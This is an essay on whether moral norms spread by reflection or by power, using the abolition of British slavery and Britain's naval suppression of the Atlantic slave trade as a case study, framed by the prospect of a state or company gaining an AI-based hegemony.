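# How Moral Norms Spread Across the World: Reflection, Dominance and the Prospect of an AI Hegemon

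## What it means for a norm to spread by reflection or by dominance

A moral norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct that people expect each other to follow. Societies that once disagreed on a moral question sometimes come to hold the same view or adopt the same rule, which is called moral convergence. The standard example is the end of legal slavery. Slavery was legal almost everywhere in 1750, and almost every country has since abolished it.

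Human Progress' *Almost all countries have ended large scale forced labor* quotes figures from the research site Our World in Data on forced labour, a wider category than slavery. Forced labour counts as "large-scale" if it is common and entrenched, and is tolerated, enabled or imposed by the authorities. Only nine countries have had no large-scale forced labour since the late eighteenth century. Almost 100 countries still had it when the Second World War ended, compared with 31 in 1975 and nine in 2024.

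Afghanistan is the reason for the "almost" in "almost nowhere". In January 2026 the Taliban's leader approved a regulation for the criminal courts. Article 15 sets punishment for an offender whether "free or enslaved", and Article 4(5) lets a "master" carry out some punishments himself, according to the translation in *The Taliban's New Criminal Regulation Legalizes Slavery, Violence, and Repression of Women* (2026), from the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security. Amnesty International's *The Taliban Must Immediately Revoke the Criminal Procedure Regulation of the Courts* (2026) also concludes that the regulation "expressly recognizes slavery". Amnesty asked the Taliban authorities whether the courts were enforcing it and got no answer.

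Schwarz and Allain (2021), in *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, distinguish abolition, which removes the laws that let one person own another, from prohibition, which makes it a crime to enslave someone. They reviewed the laws of all 193 UN member states and found that 94 appeared to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade, although Mauritania's abolition in 1981 is usually treated as the end of legal slavery. States that had ratified the relevant treaties were no more likely than the others to have passed laws to match. So governments agree on a fairly narrow principle, that the law should not recognise property in people.

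Even that narrow agreement is new, and two opposite explanations could account for the same abolition dates. In one, people in many countries thought about slavery, found the arguments against it stronger, and changed their laws. In the other, a few rich states with large navies turned against slavery for reasons of their own, and the rest followed because they had to, because it was profitable, or because they wanted to resemble the leading countries.

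Whether moral norms have spread mainly by reflection or by dominance matters for who should control advanced AI. A state, company or coalition with a large enough lead in AI could become an AI hegemon, able to set rules for the rest of the world and steer what other societies value. If past moral agreement came mainly from free reflection, a hegemon that imposed its values would shut down the process that produced that agreement. If it came mainly from power, a hegemon could perhaps produce agreement on bad values as easily as on good ones.

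### Reflection and dominance

Reflection means adopting a norm because one has weighed reasons for it and was free to reject them. A prisoner who thinks hard about the doctrine the guards teach but is not free to reject it does not meet this definition, nor does a free citizen who picks up a norm from the neighbours without thinking about it.

A norm spreads by dominance when people adopt it because another party has more power, whatever the norm's merit. A navy can enforce a good rule and a free assembly can reason its way to a bad one, so showing that a norm spread by force does not show that it is wrong. It does make agreement on the norm weaker evidence, which matters, for instance, to moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks and sometimes cite convergence in support. Agreement among fifty governments is much stronger evidence if each worked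 out the answer for itself than if they all copied it from one government.

Some cases do not fit well under either reflection or dominance. A government can adopt a norm because it happens to be convenient at home, or because its equals have done so. Most of the scholarly argument has been about cases like these.

### How one state changes another

The most useful vocabulary comes from the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, whose *How to Influence States* (2004) describes three mechanisms by which states and institutions influence other states: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. In their book *Socializing States* (2013), they renamed coercion "material inducement". "Material pressure" is a convenient term for the same thing because it covers both threats and rewards.

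Material pressure changes the incentives to adopt a norm. A government that faces a blockade or wants a loan may ban a practice even though its officials' views have not changed. Once the blockade or the loan is gone, the practice would probably return gradually, unless something else had changed in the meantime.

People are persuaded of a norm when they consider its content and come to think it is right. Persuasion is often reflection, but it is the wider category. *International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks 2005), a reply to critics, describes persuasion as involving the strategic manipulation of rhetorical frames to win acceptance. If a ministry runs every school and newspaper, people who never hear the other side can come to believe a norm sincerely without having been free to reject the reasons for it.

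Acculturation is the adoption of a norm in order to fit in with, or gain standing among, a group one looks up to, without being convinced of the norm's content. The pressure is partly internal, from the discomfort of not conforming, and partly social, from the prospect of shame or esteem. Goodman and Jinks expect this pressure to be stronger when the group is larger, matters more to the target, and has more contact with it. States have no feelings, and Goodman and Jinks accept that the people who undergo acculturation are individual officials, politicians and activists. They regard it as an open question which of these people undergo it, and under what conditions.

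Britain's treatment of the Genocide Convention shows how hard it is to tell the mechanisms apart, even with the archives open. The British government never disputed that genocide was wrong, but it thought a treaty unnecessary and nearly voted against the draft at the UN in 1948. It voted in favour after the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, cabled the foreign secretary to warn that Britain would end up in "a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa". It did not ratify the treaty until 1970, after two decades of obstruction, much of it from the Home Office, which worried that foreign governments would use the treaty to demand the extradition of political enemies.

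Goodman and Jinks, drawing on the legal historian Brian Simpson's study of the files, see acculturation here because the officials were concerned with Britain's place in the world, not the merits of a ban on genocide. In *Do States Socialize?*, Alvarez (2005) argues from the same study that the officials spent their time on specific advantages and drawbacks, would never have described themselves as copying anyone, and do not resemble the "trendy teenagers" that the theory seems to require. Alvarez suspects that all but routine decisions, at least in legalistic societies, require something closer to persuasion or coercion. The 1948 vote looks more like Goodman and Jinks's account, and the long delay more like Alvarez's. But the case is weak evidence about moral belief, because Britain already held the norm and the disagreement was over a treaty.

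The law professor Harold Koh raised another objection, calling acculturation "really an intermediate way between coercion and persuasion", a kind of incomplete persuasion. Goodman and Jinks answer that this confuses a process with its result. Acculturation often produces public conformity without private acceptance, but officials who take up a norm because it is what modern states do may also come to accept it fully. Goodman and Jinks seem right about this, since plenty of people were never argued into their deepest moral views.

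The dispute about power is more important to the question of reflection and dominance. Alvarez points out that the model states copy has increasingly reflected Western views of human rights, which put civil and political rights ahead of the economic and social rights that many developing countries favoured. A theory built on conformity is therefore open to the charge of neocolonialism. Alvarez also finds it paradoxical to spread human rights, which include the right to decide for oneself, through pressure to assimilate. Goodman and Jinks reply that decolonisation and women's suffrage spread in the same pattern as norms that suited powerful states, and that powerful states are often late to adopt human rights law. If so, acculturation does not depend on material power and sometimes gives weak states influence over strong ones.

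Their reply shows that acculturation doesn't always favour powerful states. It doesn't show how often weaker states prevail, and countries do tend to admire neighbours that are rich and well armed. Whether acculturation counts as dominance therefore depends on the case. Copying a group is a mild form of dominance if the group's prestige rests on its wealth or military strength, but not if the group consists of equals or of weaker states with a good argument. Neither case is reflection, because nobody has weighed the norm's content.

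### Where a norm starts, how it travels and why it lasts

For a norm to spread, someone first has to think of it and argue for it. Then it has to cross a border, and after that people have to keep it. These steps are often decades apart and can have different causes. A norm might begin in a religious meeting, reach another continent on a warship, and survive there because children grow up with it.

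Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of these stages to settle questions about another. The sincerity of the first campaigners against a practice does little to explain why a distant government signed a treaty forty years later. And if that government signed under threat, the threat does not explain why its citizens would now be horrified to see the practice return.

People's reasons for following a norm can change after they adopt it. Goodman and Jinks describe several ways in which an empty promise may turn into a real one. A treaty that a government signed for show gives local campaigners legitimacy and something to cite in court. Other states learn to discount empty gestures, so a government that wants the same credit next time has to do more. Officials who profess a norm in public also create expectations that are awkward to disappoint, and some come to believe what they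 keep saying, which the political theorist Jon Elster called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". The last stage is internalisation, when people hold the norm as their own and follow it without outside pressure.

How often this happens is an empirical question. Goodman and Jinks (2008), in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, considered the opposite worry, that acculturation entrenches non-compliance. Schwarz and Allain found a gap between treaties and criminal laws on slavery, which suggests that states can leave a promise unfulfilled for a long time.

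### Six tests

All three mechanisms change behaviour, so, as Goodman and Jinks note, we cannot tell from the change alone which one caused it. Six tests that draw on other evidence are practical for historical cases.

| Test | Suggests reflection | Suggests dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | The norm arose in several places with little contact | The norm came from a single source |
| Timing | Adoption came before outside pressure | Adoption followed outside pressure |
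| Interests | The norm spread against the interests of the powerful | The norm spread in line with those interests |
| Persistence | The norm outlived the pressure | The norm lapsed when the pressure stopped |
| Private belief | People hold the norm when nobody is checking | People comply in public only |
| Right of reply | Those asked to accept the norm could object, amend or refuse | They could only accept |

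None of these tests is decisive. Independent origin is good evidence of where a norm began but almost none of how it spread. Timing can mislead because governments anticipate threats, so a ruler who acts a year before the gunboats arrive may still have acted because of them. The test of interests is better evidence about the state promoting a norm than about the state adopting it, because a strong state may force a norm on a weaker one even at real cost to its own merchants.

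A norm's persistence is evidence that more than material pressure was involved, but even a norm that has lasted a century may have lasted through habit and conformity. Goodman and Jinks argue that acculturation, though slow, is especially durable, and that coercion and persuasion have trouble sustaining change without some acculturation.

Private belief is better evidence of how a norm spread. If people profess a norm in public but ignore it at home, it probably did not spread by persuasion. Sincere belief does not prove that it did, however, because beliefs can grow out of years of enforced practice, as Elster's point about hypocrisy implies. Private belief is also hard to measure in older cases. Opinion surveys are recent, so historians have to work from diaries, petitions, smuggling and other traces of what people did when they thought they could get away with it.

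Right of reply is the only one of the six tests that directly checks for the freedom that the definition of reflection requires. A population raised on one-sided teaching would pass the private belief test but fail this one. Right of reply therefore deserves more than an equal share of the weight.

The results can conflict. Suppose an empire bans imprisonment for debt, at some cost to its own bankers, and then tells a small neighbour to do the same or lose the use of the empire's ports. Campaigners in the smaller country have written against debtors' prisons for thirty years without knowing of the empire's reformers, and have lost every vote. After the threat, its assembly passes the ban in a week and refuses to hear the creditors. A century later the empire is gone, the ban still stands, and in anonymous surveys nine people in ten say it is wrong to jail a debtor.

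Independent origin, interests, persistence and private belief all suggest reflection here, while timing and right of reply suggest dominance. The stages have different explanations, so the four-to-two count in favor of reflection doesn't settle the question. Local argument accounts for where the norm began, and the threat accounts for when it became law. Why it lasted is unclear, because people who grew up without debtors' prisons may never have heard the case for them. The results of the earlier votes would be the most useful extra evidence. If the campaigners had been gaining seats at every election, the empire probably changed only the date of the ban, but if they had been stuck at a fifth of the assembly for thirty years, the empire may be the reason there was a ban at all.

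## Britain turns against its own slave trade and slavery, 1787–1838

The slave trade was thriving when a campaign against it began in Britain in 1787. British ships carried around 50,000 Africans a year to Caribbean colonies where half a million people lived in slavery, according to short essays by Walvin, Radburn and two other historians. Investors could normally expect a steady return of slightly under 10 per cent (Stamatov 2014, *Beyond and against capitalism*). Yet Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

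No stronger state pressed Britain to abolish its slave trade or slavery, so if moral norms ever spread by reflection, there should be signs of it here. There are some, but the campaign also drew on wounded national pride, and it succeeded in the end partly because rebellions frightened Parliament.

### Doubts that never became a movement

Lawyers in the Roman and medieval traditions held that slavery was contrary to natural law and existed only by human convention. In the mid-sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. In parts of West Africa, Islamic revivals tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British Empire, described these cases on the 80,000 Hours podcast and sees them as challenges to particular practices; nobody had built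 a movement to end slavery everywhere.

Even being enslaved did not always turn people against slavery. Brown describes some slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria who were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually reached England, got home, and went back to selling people. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled when they could, which Brown also counts as antislavery, but most were trying to free themselves and their families, and destroying the whole system was far beyond their power.

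Ignorance, then, does not explain the long delay. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with attitudes to eating meat today, when people know the case against it and carry on. He thinks people rarely mobilise around an ethical view, and that we need to explain why a few did.

The first community to do so was the Society of Friends, or Quakers, a Protestant group committed to peace and simplicity. Some Quakers objected to slavery as early as the 1680s, although others owned slaves or traded in them. The Friends had no clergy who could overrule a dissenter, and the objectors could point out that slavery depended on violence and paid for luxury. By the 1770s Quakers in Pennsylvania had made giving up slaves a condition of membership. At this stage they aimed to purify the Society rather than change the law.

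Quakers in the northern colonies could question slavery without threatening the whole economy, because slaves there were often only 5 or 10 per cent of the population and did the same work as poor white people. In Barbados, a sugar colony with many Quakers, the majority quickly silenced the dissenters. The rich Quakers of London congratulated the Americans on their decision but refused to lobby Parliament about it. Anthony Benezet of Philadelphia did the most to spread the argument outside the Society, by sending pamphlets all over North America and England.

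### How the American war made antislavery useful

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) explains how Quaker objections to slavery became a public cause. American colonists resisting Parliament's taxes could not win their case by appealing to British rights, because Parliament was supreme under the British constitution. They appealed to natural rights instead, and Benezet asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers mocked the colonists as slaveholders who preached liberty, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side intended to free anyone, but their argument made slavery something people could be blamed for, so opposing it became a way to show good character.

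In 1772 Lord Mansfield ruled that the owner of James Somerset, a slave, could not forcibly ship him out of England. The ruling was narrow, but the public took it to mean that English law did not recognise slavery. This let Britons think of slavery as an American vice.

After Britain lost the war, some of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and antislavery offered a way to recover moral standing. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, mentions evangelicals who hoped the cause would make piety fashionable and Quakers who hoped it would strengthen their identity as a denomination. Brown does not think such motives made anyone insincere. Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the most important English campaigner, was a young man hoping to make his name, and he was also horrified by the slave trade and worked against it for twenty years.

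### From the London committee to the end of apprenticeship

Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in May 1787. They campaigned against the trade but not against slavery itself, partly because they expected slavery to decline once the supply of captives stopped. They published pamphlets, testimony and a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showing 454 people packed into its hold.

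About 100 petitions against the slave trade reached Parliament in 1788. In 1792 there were 519, with roughly 390,000 signatures, more petitions than Parliament had ever received on one subject in a single session. Around the same time Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar. The boycott gave women, who had no vote and rarely signed these early petitions, a way to take part in the campaign.

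The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and the French Revolution soon made reform look dangerous. The next chance came in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died and a new ministry took office that included Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who had both long favoured abolition. They had come into office for other reasons, but abolition was one of the few things their short-lived ministry could agree on, and Parliament passed the act abolishing the trade in 1807.

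Slavery did not decline as the abolitionists had hoped. They asked for a register of slaves to catch smugglers, then for better treatment, then for gradual and finally for immediate emancipation. West Indian slaveholders had friends in the Tory governments of the 1820s and helped write the rules for their own plantations. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote for reasons unrelated to slavery, and the new Parliament was much more open to the abolitionists. In 1833 it received more than 5,000 petitions against slavery, with well over a million signatures, and passed the Slavery Abolition Act.

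The act took effect in August 1834. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. Many in the British elite disliked slavery but worried that if Parliament could confiscate slaves it could confiscate other property, and the payment reassured them. Only children under six became free at once. Everyone else had to work for up to six years as an "apprentice", mostly unpaid and usually for their former owner. Apprentices resisted, campaigners in Britain publicised how they were flogged, and the colonial legislatures ended the scheme on 1 August 1838, two years early.

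### Had slavery stopped paying?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain came to condemn slavery because its economic interests had changed. Williams argued that slavery had helped to finance British industry, but that after American independence the West Indian colonies were in decline and manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer needed them.

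Seymour Drescher attacked the claim of decline in *Econocide* (1977), using trade figures that showed the slave colonies were at least as important to British commerce just before 1807 as they had been before the American Revolution. The title, a pun on "suicide", refers to the idea that Britain had killed off a healthy part of its own economy. Most specialists now accept that the decline came after abolition. Wyman-McCarthy adds that the other half of Williams's thesis, about the rise of free-market ideology, has lasted better.

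Some historians have looked for a subtler link between capitalism and abolition. David Brion Davis argued that attacking slavery suited industrialists because it made wage labour look like freedom. Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance commerce taught people to trace the remote effects of their actions, and so to feel responsible for distant suffering. Stamatov has a good objection to each theory. Against Davis, he points out that industrialists in France and Catalonia supported slavery. Against Haskell, he points out that British slave traders ran complicated ventures across the Atlantic in something close to a free market, so they should have been among the first to feel this responsibility, yet none of them joined the abolitionists.

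Economic change may still have made abolition less costly for Britain. Trade with India was growing, and older colonies such as Jamaica had exhausted some of their soil, although British Guiana made large profits until slavery ended. But a lower cost does not explain why people wanted abolition, and Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

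The philosopher Nigel Pleasants offers a different material explanation. He argues that people went along with slavery, whatever they thought of its morality, because they could not see how to do without it. In his view, wage labour had to be available before moral criticism could have much effect. This would explain why centuries of doubt achieved so little. It also fits the Pennsylvania Quakers, who lived among free workers.

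It fits 1833 less well. Abolitionists promised that free workers would produce more than slaves, but the planters predicted that free labour would fail on the sugar estates, and Brown thinks they were largely right. Parliament acted while it was still in doubt whether free labour would work. Wage labour may have been necessary for abolition, but it was not enough, since the Netherlands also had plenty of it and produced no comparable movement.

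### What enslaved people contributed

In August 1791 slaves rose in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony. They forced the French authorities there to proclaim emancipation in 1793, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. British defenders of the slave trade used the violence as a warning against reform, but the rising also ruined Britain's main competitor in sugar.

Revolts in Britain's own colonies had a clearer effect. Major ones broke out in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831–32. As many as 60,000 people joined the Jamaican revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. Gelien Matthews, writing alongside Walvin and Radburn, describes how abolitionists used these revolts to argue for reform and then for emancipation. After the Jamaican revolt, the minutes of the London Anti-Slavery Society recorded that only Parliament could offer security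 against more "bloody and calamitous scenes". A politician could accept this argument about the danger of further revolts without caring about the slaves.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks resistance also taught people about morality. People who can enforce their wishes on others tend to confuse what they want with what is right, and argument alone seldom corrects them. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) holds that moral learning depends on "contention", which includes lawsuits, protest and revolution as well as debate.

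The Prindle Institute for Ethics' interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) gives an example from the United States. Slaveholders filled volumes with claims that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Yet slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers moved south to become slaves. This pattern is evidence about slavery that nobody could have obtained by consulting their own intuitions.

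Abolitionists had the same bias. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights for women at once but thought most slaves should wait decades for freedom. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, in a passage the Acton Institute quotes.

Anderson compares contention to a double-blind drug trial, which makes a result more trustworthy but does not guarantee that it is true. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) uses the same idea to avoid a circular argument. Calling abolition progress simply because we agree with it assumes the answer, but we can ask whether the process that produced abolition tended to reduce bias.

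Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, replies that this is not what happened in Britain between 1787 and 1807. Most of the people who organised the campaign, signed its petitions and joined its boycotts were white Britons. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote books that helped the cause, but black abolitionists were a small minority. The public also did not need to learn that slavery was wrong, since even the trade's defenders mostly avoided the moral question and talked about prosperity.

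According to Tam, Britons' idea of national honour changed. They had taken pride in their commerce and in the security of property, but abolitionists persuaded them that trading in people disgraced a nation that stood for liberty.

Anderson and Tam also disagree about John Newton, a devout slave-ship captain. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Anderson cites Newton as someone who had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. Tam cites evidence, which other scholars dispute, that Newton had changed his mind before the movement began and only later dared to say so. Either way, we can learn little from Newton about the people who signed petitions against the trade, because he had made his living from it.

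Tam is more convincing about 1807, but her argument does not extend to 1833, which Anderson's account explains better. By then revolts in the colonies were shaping the debate in London, partly through missionaries. When the authorities in Demerara accused the missionary John Smith of being behind the revolt of 1823, many British churchgoers came to see the repression of slaves as the persecution of fellow Christians.

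### Reflection and chance

Among free Britons, the campaign does well on the right-of-reply test. The slaveholders had allies in Parliament, argued their case for decades and won most of the early votes. Nobody had to sign a petition. The norm also spread against the interests of a rich and well-organised industry. Enslaved people had no vote, and Brown says the abolitionists hardly asked them what they wanted. But their escapes and revolts had already shown that they did not accept slavery.

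The petitioners' motives are harder to judge. Few knew a slaveholder, signing required no sacrifice, and opposing slavery had become part of being British. Some had weighed the arguments and others were following their neighbours, which would be acculturation, but we cannot tell from the number of signatures how many belonged to each group. The sugar boycott is better evidence of conviction because it required a small sacrifice every day. Reflection probably explains why the Quakers turned against slavery and why their case persuaded so many outsiders. National pride helps to explain the size of the movement, while party politics and the fear of revolt strongly influenced when the two acts passed.

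Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely", given what the world was like in the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable. The two statements are compatible if the unlikely step was the first one, the formation of a permanent antislavery lobby in Britain. Brown thinks it was, and that some kind of victory became far more likely once the lobby existed.

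In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about our duties to later generations, the philosopher William MacAskill relies on Brown's work to argue that the end of slavery was not inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in that moment.

An 80,000 Hours summary of Brown's interview argues that abolition was contingent because, if it had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements over the course of history, and only one ever lasted. This is good evidence that the right conditions were rare before 1750, but weaker evidence about what would have happened later, as literacy, cheap print and elected assemblies spread. The naval campaign that followed Britain's success, which the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape have studied, also makes it hard to know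 what other countries would have done if left alone.

Abolition did not come entirely from Britain. The rebels of Saint-Domingue won emancipation forty years before the British act, contrary to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Several northern American states had also begun to end slavery by the mid-1780s, but Quakers had campaigned there too, so those states are not independent of the British case. Haiti suggests that slaves somewhere would have kept fighting for their freedom even without an abolition committee in London. But almost every other slave revolt had failed, and, as Brown believes, slavery could well have lasted deep into the twentieth century without a movement among free citizens of a powerful state.

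## Britain forces other countries out of the Atlantic slave trade, 1807–1867

The act of 1807 applied only to British subjects, ships and colonies. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Abolitionists expected other countries to give up the trade once its largest carrier had left, but traders under other flags took it over. According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), they shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade from 1811 to 1850. Cuba, the last big importer, did not ban the trade effectively until 1867.

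The abolitionists had won at home with petitions and votes, but British governments used money, treaties and warships abroad. Dominance should therefore be much easier to find in this stage than in the first.

### Treaties, courts and patrols

While Britain was at war with France and its allies, the navy could seize enemy slave ships under the ordinary rules of war, but it lost that right when peace came. In June 1814 abolitionists collected a record 750,000 signatures urging the government to seek a universal ban in the peace negotiations, but the powers at Vienna only declared the trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality". In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled in the case of the ship *Le Louis* that the navy could not search foreign vessels in peacetime without a treaty. He held that even the liberation of Africa did not justify "trampling on the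 independence of other states".

Britain therefore needed each country's consent. It paid Spain and Portugal, by then the main countries still in the trade, in return for promises to restrict it. To enforce these promises, British diplomats also asked for a mutual right of search, which let the warships of either country stop and search the other's merchant ships. In practice, Britain supplied nearly all the patrols. Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator, which left the southern route to Brazil open.

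Captured ships went before mixed courts, made up of judges from both countries. The first Anglo-Portuguese courts sat in Sierra Leone and Rio de Janeiro. Whether a ship was condemned could depend on the judge's nationality. Britain wanted the courts to be able to condemn a ship that was obviously fitted out for slaving, even if the navy caught it before any captives were aboard.

Over several decades the treaties spread across Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and both coasts of Africa. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021) calls them one of the first international treaty regimes. But slave traders could still avoid being searched by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. The United States refused a right of search until 1862, so many slavers sailed under the American flag. France accepted a right of search in 1831, but the seizure of French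 ships caused so much anger there that Britain had to agree to suspend it in 1845.

The navy's West Africa Squadron enforced the treaties at sea. It had fewer than ten ships on station before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Traders responded with faster ships, decoys and insurance against capture. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), an article on the campaign against the Brazilian trade, cites an estimate that the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic.

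The people found on captured ships had no say in where they went and were not free in any ordinary sense. The historian Alan Lester, drawing on work by Richard Anderson, describes how the 1807 act required officials to enlist them or bind them as unpaid apprentices for up to fourteen years. At least 8,000 were forced into the army or navy. Others went to masters in Sierra Leone. Officials later moved some 15,000 people from Sierra Leone to the West Indies, where emancipation had left planters short of labour.

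From the late 1830s Britain also used force without a treaty. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, got Parliament to authorise the seizure of Portuguese slave ships in 1839, and Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty three years later. In 1840 a naval captain, Joseph Denman, destroyed eight slave barracks at Gallinas on the West African coast. But in 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids, and a slave trader sued Denman for damages.

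Britain was more careful with countries that could fight back. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. It backed down again in 1858, after British naval searches in Cuban waters raised fears that the United States might seize the island. On the right-of-reply test, the United States and France could refuse Britain's terms and did, whereas Portugal and Brazil could refuse only until the British navy arrived.

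### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape chose to study Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade because they think it is the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They define a costly moral action as one that meets three conditions: the state justifies it on moral grounds, it harms its citizens' material interests on balance, and many or most citizens can see that it has a cost. They estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years.

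| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly average, per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic, legal and naval costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trading given up, with the sale of goods to slavers | 0.55 |
| Fall in West African exports | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
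| Dearer sugar for households in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total equals the figure for West African exports, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders. Both totals are far above modern foreign aid. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996, and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.8 per cent.

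About 5,000 British people also died, mostly sailors killed by disease. Relative to population, that is equivalent to about 55,000 deaths in the United States of the 1990s. The searches also damaged relations with France and contributed to war scares with the United States and Spain. In the thirty-five years after 1807, the output of Britain's sugar colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while that of competing slave economies, which were still importing slaves, more than tripled.

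Lester objects to British newspapers and politicians citing the 1.8 per cent as the cost of the West Africa Squadron. Only the first row of the table covers the suppression of other countries' trade. The rest is compensation, or income Britain would have had if it had kept trading and owning slaves. Giving up that income was a real sacrifice and fits Kaufmann and Pape's definition, but it came mostly from Britain's own abolition. Leaving aside the deaths and the quarrels with other powers, pushing the norm onto other countries cost about one two-thousandth of national income, which a dominant naval power could afford almost indefinitely.

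### Why Britain kept going

By 1850 Britain had campaigned against the slave trade for four decades with little success, and British consumers wanted cheap sugar. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence to religion and party politics at home.

Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, formed the core of the antislavery movement. The law barred them from universities and some public offices and made them pay tithes to a church they did not belong to. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and many believed that God would punish the whole nation for it. Because they feared for the country's survival, they cared little about the price of sugar. The abolitionist James Stephen, an Anglican who shared this fear, attributed the dangers England faced in 1807 to God's wrath and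 told readers to look for its sources in Africa and the West Indies.

Kaufmann and Pape call this motive parochial, as opposed to a cosmopolitan concern for all people equally. Dissenters accepted that Africans were children of God, but they knew little about African societies and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers. The contrast may be too sharp. Someone can fear punishment for a sin because it is a terrible thing to do to another person, so the fear does not show that Dissenters lacked sympathy. The fear does help explain why sympathy led to action in this case, when it often does not.

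Dissenters were a minority, so they needed politicians to turn their convictions into policy. Neither main party could safely offend them, because after the Reform Act of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, while the gap between the parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 was between 4 and 16 per cent of the vote. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups vote for each other's favourite measures. The "saints" agreed on little except slavery, so they could not offer votes on other measures in return, and the politicians who accepted their programme got only a better reputation and some protection at the next election.

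In 1841 the Whig government proposed to cut the duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell. Parliament equalised the duties on foreign and colonial sugar in 1846, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record set in the 1780s.

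In 1850 William Hutt, an MP who favoured free trade, moved to end the patrols and the treaties behind them. The Commons rejected the motion by 232 votes to 154. In *The Long Campaign* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols. According to a summary of their results in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), ideology was the main factor in whether an MP supported the patrols, which suggests that Britain continued them out of principle.

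This account gives conviction a larger role than Kaufmann and Pape do, although the two are compatible if Dissenting voters helped to elect MPs who already believed in the cause. The 1850 vote is imperfect evidence of belief, however, because Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign if they lost. Some of the 176 Liberals and Whigs who voted for the patrols may have done so to keep their government in office. The 33 Protectionists who voted for the patrols had no such reason, but 89 other Protectionists voted with Hutt.

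### Brazil gives way

Brazil was the largest market for slaves by mid-century. When Brazil became independent of Portugal, Britain made recognition conditional on trading privileges and a promise to outlaw the slave trade. The resulting treaty of 1826 allowed Britain to treat Brazilian slave trading as piracy once the ban took effect. Brazil passed the promised law in 1831, but hardly anyone enforced it, and the trade boomed later in the decade as European demand for sugar, coffee and cotton grew. One would expect this if a government adopted a norm under material pressure and the pressure then eased.

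In 1845 Brazil declared that the 1826 treaty had lapsed and closed the mixed court at Rio, as Sullivan records in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Lord Aberdeen, who had replaced Palmerston as foreign secretary, had earlier insisted on using only lawful means. He now relied on the treaty's piracy clause, and Parliament passed what became known as the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and bring them before British courts. The government's lawyers supported the plan at first but later doubted that it was legal.

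Palmerston, back in office, sent more warships to the Brazilian coast in 1849. By June 1850 they were entering harbours, burning slave ships and landing men, and at Paranaguá a Brazilian fort exchanged fire with one of the warships. On 8 July most of the Chamber of Deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the Council of State met under the emperor and decided to give way. In September Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade, and by 1853 the trade had almost ended.

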